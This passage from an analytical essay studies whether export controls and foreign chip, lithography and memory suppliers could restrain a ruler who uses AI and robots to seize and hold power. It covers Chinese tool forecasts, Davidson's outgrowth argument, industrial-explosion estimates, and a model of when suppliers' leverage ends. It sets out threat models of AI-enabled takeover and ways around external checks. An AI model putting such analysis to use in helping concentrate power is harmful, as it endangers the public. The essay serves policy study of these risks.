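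Forecasts for other milestones sound more optimistic. In March 2026 the chip analyst Dylan Patel predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. In September, analysts at the bank UBS expected high-volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years, but no Chinese EUV machines within ten. They compared China's position with ASML's in about 2004. Patel and the AI Futures Project could both be right about EUV, because ASML had machines from 2006 until 2019 that could count as pre-commercial.

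Announcements have been less reliable than any of these forecasts. In December 2023, an SMEE shareholder said online that SMEE had built a 28-nanometre machine, then quickly deleted the post. The AI Futures Project recommends watching whether chipmakers such as SMIC, China's largest, use Chinese machines in regular production.

The next table turns the forecasts into replacement times, counted from the first major restriction on each tool.

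| Tool | First major restriction | Chinese substitute at scale | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition machines | 2022 | By 2025, for many steps | About 3 years |
| Immersion DUV machines of any kind | 2023 | 2028–2031 (UBS) | 5 to 8 years |
| DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips | 2023 | 2032–2038 (AI Futures Project) | 9 to 15 years |
| EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips | 2019 | 2037–2044 (AI Futures Project) | 18 to 25 years |

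A country that started developing its own tools only after its supplies stopped would need longer than China, which already had toolmakers in every category. Even China would need more time to replace EUV machines than almost any power grab takes. But a Chinese ruler would not have to replace them to stay in power, because China already makes AI chips without EUV.

### AI chips: output, stockpiles and rented machines

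Huawei is the main Chinese designer of AI accelerators, and SMIC makes most of its chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading accelerator, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, around twice as many as in 2025.

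Demand is much higher. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024, and Chinese companies have expanded their AI services since. A 910C also does only about a third as many calculations a second as a Blackwell, so 600,000 of them would provide roughly as much computing power as 200,000 Blackwells. The allied frontier-model project that Leicht described would need three million Blackwells.

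Some of Huawei's output relies on foreign-made chips and memory. Analyst Gregory Allen reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor chips for Huawei, which had ordered them through front companies. Each Ascend 910C accelerator uses two, so that stock could supply about a million accelerators. Chinese companies also stockpiled South Korean high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Once these stocks run out, Huawei will depend on SMIC's ageing ASML machines and on Chinese memory makers that have only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory.

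Smuggling adds a smaller amount. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia machines abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. That computing, like other cloud services, could be cut off within hours.

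A Chinese ruler could lose all rented and smuggled computing power and still have enough for domestic control. Transcribing every phone call in the earlier example took about 1,700 accelerators for 50 million people, so 1.4 billion people would need about 49,000. At Kessler's lower figure of 200,000 a year, Huawei could make that many in three months. If it kept up that rate and a quarter of all accelerators failed each year, the stock would level off at 800,000 (200,000/0.25), about 16 times what the transcription needs.

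### Did the controls slow China or build its toolmakers?

Supporters of the controls can point to a widening gap in manufacturing. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and a Chinese phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC appeared in 2023. In 2026, 7 nanometres is still China's most advanced process in large-scale production, while TSMC is making 2-nanometre chips. SMIC has tried to reach 5 nanometres without EUV, but too few of the chips work. This stagnation would be hard to explain without the embargo on EUV machines, which China would otherwise have bought.

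Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. SMEE built a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but sold almost none, because a chipmaker that could buy from ASML had no reason to risk its wafers on a worse machine. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a Chinese lithography machine in its factory. Since then, factories that fear losing foreign tools have started testing Chinese ones.

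They have also provided the money. Naura's revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan, about four and a half times its revenue for all of 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. ASML's Roger Dassen said in October 2026 that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in this argument because it would lose sales under the act, but SMEE's history suggests that Dassen is right about the importance of customers.

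Export controls probably both reduced the number of advanced chips China could make in the 2020s and brought forward the date when it will no longer need foreign tools. It is uncertain how much they brought that date forward. China launched lithography programmes in 2002 and 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015, all before the first restriction in the table. Its chipmakers were also building so many factories that Chinese toolmakers would have grown anyway. American Affairs describes AI competition with the United States as the main force behind the effort now, although the controls are part of the reason China needs to replace Nvidia's chips.

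Researchers could separate these causes by comparing purchases of the same type of tool by restricted and unrestricted Chinese factories. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Chinese share of etching machines purchased rises from 15 to 55 per cent at restricted factories and from 15 to 35 per cent at unrestricted ones. The general trend would account for 20 points of the increase at restricted factories, and the controls for the other 20. This would probably understate the effect of the controls, because unrestricted factories may fear that they will be restricted next, and the government presses all factories to buy Chinese tools.

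China's share of ASML's sales is expected to fall from a third in 2025 to a fifth in 2026. This is weaker evidence that China has replaced foreign tools, because five Chinese machines cannot explain the drop. Tighter restrictions, earlier stockpiling and a surge of orders from AI chipmakers elsewhere are more likely causes.

The MATCH Act would be close to a natural experiment because it would cut off named companies, such as SMIC and CXMT, from ASML's machines and servicing. If those companies then ordered many more Chinese lithography machines than other Chinese chipmakers did, Dassen's warning would look correct. If their output of advanced chips fell and stayed low for years, the act's supporters would have achieved their aim. Both could happen, since a company cut off from ASML may have to order Chinese machines years before they work well.

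## Could advanced AI remove the dependence?

The forecasts that China will need around two decades to replace foreign EUV machines assume its engineers will learn at roughly the pace ASML's did. If AI systems could do much of the engineering, a country might copy its suppliers' technology far sooner. A country whose economy was growing very fast might also withstand losing those suppliers for a while.

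### Davidson's case for outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson makes the argument about growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and calls his conclusions tentative. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

An economy today can build more factories but can't manufacture workers to staff them. With AGI it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would buy more chips and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

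*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.002, an economy of 50 grows by 10 per cent a year and an economy of 25 by 5 per cent, and the gap keeps widening. (The equation gives the larger economy infinite output after ten years, so it can describe only part of the path.)

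Countries that trade with one another grow together, however, so what matters is the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to go it alone, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be

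(8 × 25) / (8 × 25 + 75) ≈ 73 per cent,

close to Davidson's own figure of about 70.

Davidson accepts that no country is self-sufficient. Without trade, for example, the United States would have to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could make more chips. A sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but a country that had 60 per cent of world output before the break would still have 60 per cent after it. It could use that position to bargain for better terms, or it could decouple gradually, so that its output kept rising, though more slowly than with trade.

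The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, since copying is cheaper than inventing. Davidson is least sure about this step. The government would have to ban its companies from selling AI services and robots to most of the world, which would cost them a lot of money and offend many voters. A small group that had staged a coup might do it anyway. It might want power for its own sake, and it could enforce the ban with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy. If Davidson is right, the rulers whom foreign suppliers would most want to restrain would also be the most willing to lose those suppliers.

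### What a threefold loss would do

At today's growth rates, losing two-thirds of output would be a catastrophe. Output would have to triple to recover, which would take about 44 years at 2.5 per cent annual growth (ln 3 / ln 1.025) but only 1.6 years if the economy doubled every year (ln 3 / ln 2).

That second figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the break doesn't change the growth rate. In Davidson's equation, a threefold fall in output also cuts the growth rate to a third, and recovery takes 2/*g* years, where *g* is the growth rate before the break. For an economy that was doubling every year, *g* is ln 2, or 0.69, so recovery takes 2.9 years. A chip embargo could make recovery take longer, since such an economy adds workers by adding chips. Even so, a determined ruler might well accept several bad years.

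It matters more that Davidson's example spreads the loss evenly. Let *s* be the leader's share of world output before the break. Suppose the leader's output falls by a factor of *a* and everyone else's by a factor of *b*. The leader keeps more than half only if

*a*/*b* < *s*/(1 − *s*).

If the leader's output falls by a factor of *a* and everyone else's by a factor of *b*, a leader that starts with a 60 per cent share keeps more than half of the total only if *a*/*b* is below 1.5. If the leader's output falls fivefold and everyone else's twofold, the leader drops from 60 to 12 and the others from 40 to 20. The leader's share is then 37.5 per cent, and the others are on course to outgrow it.

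A trade cutoff would probably hurt other countries first and an American ruler later. Other countries would lose American cloud services and AI models within hours. The ruler's installed chips would keep working, but the loss of Dutch servicing for chipmaking machines, Japanese photoresist and South Korean memory would do more damage each year. The ruler might look better off than other countries after one year but worse off after five.

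The others would also have to keep trading with one another. If the remaining 20 split into a Chinese bloc of 8 and a democratic bloc of 12, the leader, with 12, would match its largest rival. An American ruler would therefore gain a lot by keeping China and the democracies apart, for example by offering one of them a separate deal.

Gradual decoupling avoids the sudden loss, and Davidson finds it especially plausible. It would also be hard for suppliers to respond to, because elected American governments already subsidise domestic chip factories. But it takes years, and the ruler remains exposed to a cut-off until it is finished. It also conflicts with the plan to keep technology from spreading. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most factories and workers are there. American AI would instruct workers in Germany, for example, on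 how to build better robots with German machines. A ruler who banned such arrangements would give up the quickest way to produce the robots.

### Would a usurper hold half the world economy?

An American ruler who seized power soon would hold about a quarter of world output (*s* ≈ 0.25). A break in trade would then leave the ruler with more than half only if other countries' output fell by a factor more than three times as large as America's. That is hard to imagine, because those countries have nearly all the makers of lithography machines, photoresist and high-bandwidth memory.

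Davidson points out that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. But the allies are the suppliers in question, and a power grab might drive them away. They would also have to worry about being excluded later. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, but a ruler who had just ended democracy at home could hardly appeal to it.

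The United States would have to triple its output, with no growth elsewhere, to produce half of world output alone. A coup would require far less AI than tripling the economy would. Machines that could police a country might be ready years before the American economy had tripled, so a usurper could easily take power while the country still produced a quarter of world output, then try to expand the economy while foreign suppliers were still selling to it. The suppliers would have their best chance to act during those years.

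China might instead pass half of world output if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI and still win the race for industrial dominance. States that rent most of their computing have no realistic route to half of world output, so the argument from size doesn't apply to them.

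### How fast could machines build more machines?

Researchers call very fast growth driven by robots that build more robots an *industrial explosion*. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of its speed. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output went into expanding production. With American production methods from 2017, output would double roughly every year. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

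The robots would be cheap compared with wages. A $30,000 robot that ran around the clock and replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Growth would be slower at the start, because hardly any of these robots exist and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If all American output grew at the same pace as electricity generation, it would take a little over five years to triple and reach half of world output, assuming no growth elsewhere.

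Binder doesn't consider a country that has lost its imports, and the method is poorly suited to that case. The tables have 402 categories, too few to distinguish an EUV machine from a much simpler chipmaking tool. Binder's answer to bottlenecks also works for labour but not for imports. If machines could do 19 tasks in every 20, the people freed from those 19 could move to the last one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But a country with 19 of the 20 inputs for a chip can't turn extra supplies of those 19 into the missing one.

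The whole calculation also depends on AGI, and Binder says current systems are not close to it. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, but they are a long way from running a factory. The person who shared an interview with Binder on a forum (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That seems a fair reading.

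Binder predicts that factories would probably hire more people in the early years of the boom, because robots would still be scarce. Davidson and MacAskill likewise expect a first phase in which AI systems direct human workers, before robots can build more robots without human help. During this period, a usurper who had replaced the police with machines would need many builders, machinists and technicians to replace foreign suppliers. Those workers could strike or do the job badly, so trying to escape foreign leverage would give some power back to people at home.

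### Copying a lithography machine or a photoresist

AI is already speeding up chip design, but that is the step in which the United States least needs foreign help. OpenAI halved the usual development time for its Jalapeño chip with help from its own models, according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026). *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also improved parts of an AMD accelerator by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area, reportedly a year's progress in under five months.

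The evidence on research in general is more mixed. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's agents were completing, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

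All of this is work on computers, but copying ASML or a Japanese chemical company would also mean making physical things, which is harder to speed up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), puts the time to build a chip factory at 2.5 to 6.5 years. Nobody has yet tried to replace a whole supplier with AI, so the entries below are inferences from how the industry works now.

| Part of the job | What AI could speed up | What would stay slow |
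|---|---|---|
| Designing mirrors, light sources and resists | Simulating thousands of candidates and discarding most of them | Making and measuring the few that look promising |
| Process control | Noticing in sensor data that a temperature or exposure has drifted | Waiting up to six months for a finished chip to show whether a change worked |
| Espionage | Breaking into suppliers' networks and sorting the stolen files | Learning skills that nobody wrote down |
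| Precision parts | Planning the polishing and correcting errors | Polishing itself: ZEISS needs more than a year for its newest mirrors |
| Qualification | Choosing which settings to test | Running test wafers and checking that the chips last |

Let *D* be the years of a project that AI can speed up, *a* the factor by which it does so, and *S* the years it can't touch. The replacement time is then

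*T* = *D*/*a* + *S*.

Suppose a 20-year project consists of 12 years of design and analysis and 8 years of building and testing. (The split is invented.) If AI makes the design and analysis ten times faster, *T* falls to 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 years. Making them a thousand times faster would save only about one more year, while halving the time for building and testing would save four years.

Money and robots could reduce *S* somewhat. A government could have ten different mirror designs made at once instead of one after another. This helps less if engineers need the results from the first mirror to know what to try in the second.

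An American ruler would start well ahead of a Chinese one, because the United States already makes many of the chipmaking tools and has EUV machines running. The ruler would need spare parts, photoresist and memory before a complete new lithography machine, and an AI-assisted programme might produce usable parts and photoresist within a few years. China has less lithography technology to build on but more factories and engineers.

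### Do people and organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but trials still take years.

They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

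AI systems trying to copy a supplier would get clear but slow feedback. Engineers can easily check whether a mirror is smooth enough or a chip works, but only after a year of polishing or months in a factory. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost at once, so AI's success in mathematics and software is a poor guide to how soon it could replace ZEISS.

A usurper could remove some of the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe. A usurper who controls the courts can ignore planning laws, seize land and order companies to share their secrets, but can't make a photoresist work in a new factory by decree. Managers who fear the usurper may also hide failed tests, which would slow learning.

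### When does a lead in AI last?

Sytsma's report models two competing blocs, a leader and a follower, to study when a country that leads in AI stays ahead. It tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. The leader starts three months to two years ahead. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of 4,000 simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

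Nearly all of those extreme cases (96 per cent) included an *intelligence explosion*, in which better AI speeds up the improvement of AI. The figure is high partly because Sytsma's inputs made intelligence explosions common. One parameter sets how a technology gap changes on its own, and a positive value means an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of all simulations (0.50/0.80) had one. These percentages describe how the model behaves and aren't estimates of what is likely.

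Sytsma then tested what happens if the follower tries to deny the leader chips and supplies once the leader's income is five times the follower's. Without an intelligence explosion, weak denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 30 per cent of cases and strong denial in 93 per cent, though there were only about 80 such simulations. With an intelligence explosion, even strong denial worked in just 11.5 per cent of cases. Strong denial that began earlier, while the gap was still small, prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes driven by an intelligence explosion.

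The result for intelligence explosions may understate suppliers' leverage. Strong denial in the model lowers the technology number by only 0.06, enough to turn it negative in about an eighth of the range from 0 to 0.50. Losing most new chips might slow AI research much more, since experiments need chips. But the model also leaves out what the follower would lose by imposing the embargo, because its blocs don't trade with each other. The finding about timing depends less on these modeling choices, because a self-reinforcing gap is easier to stop while it is small.

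### The window between automated policing and automated production

Withholding supplies should restrain a ruler most when the ruler needs foreign goods to replace soldiers and officials with machines. Before then, the ruler still relies on people who can refuse orders, and the state uses too few machines for an embargo to matter much. The restraint should weaken once the ruler can make the machines at home.

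Let *M* be the year in which machines could replace enough enforcers for a power grab, and *F* the year in which domestic industry could supply those machines. As in the first section, *d* is the delay before suppliers act and *b* the time from the cut-off until shortages hurt. The threat can restrain a ruler who seizes power in year *t* only if

*M* ≤ *t* < *F* − (*d* + *b*).

If *M* is 2030, *F* is 2042, *d* is one year and *b* is four years (all invented figures), suppliers have leverage over power grabs from 2030 until 2037. A ruler who seized power in 2038 would not run short of supplies until 2043, after domestic factories had replaced the imports. The suppliers' leverage therefore ends five years before the country stops depending on them.

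The period could end much sooner. If the ruler had already installed enough chips to run the police for ten years, *b* would be ten and the period would last only until 2031. It is longest for a ruler who is short of robots and computing when seizing power and must keep buying them to complete the takeover.

An intelligence explosion or cheap, capable robots would bring *F* forward. The memory and packaging plants that companies are now building in the United States for commercial reasons would too. A ruler who planned ahead could start work on substitutes before the power grab, and a usurper with Chinese support might not need to make them. *F* would come later if suppliers kept their most specialised work and experienced engineers at home, or if, as Davidson expects, American AI companies came to rely on foreign factories.

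An early cut-off could delay *F*, because a ruler with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between simulating photoresists and surveillance. This gives suppliers another reason to act quickly and makes it riskier to wait for proof of a power grab.

A longer period of leverage can leave people worse off. If AI could replace the police five years earlier, *M* would come sooner and the period would lengthen, but people would lose their power to refuse five years sooner and would have to rely on foreign governments for protection instead. Keeping humans in the police and the army for longer would delay *M*, which would shorten the period but make everyone safer.

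China will probably reach *F* earlier than most countries because it has a large manufacturing base and is already replacing foreign tools. A small state that rents its computing might never reach *F* on its own. Binder thinks an automated economy could arise almost anywhere, but such a state would have to import the first robots, chips and AI models. A supplier of finished robots could later stop deliveries, but it would have much less left to withhold if it had sold the state a robot factory able to build more factories.
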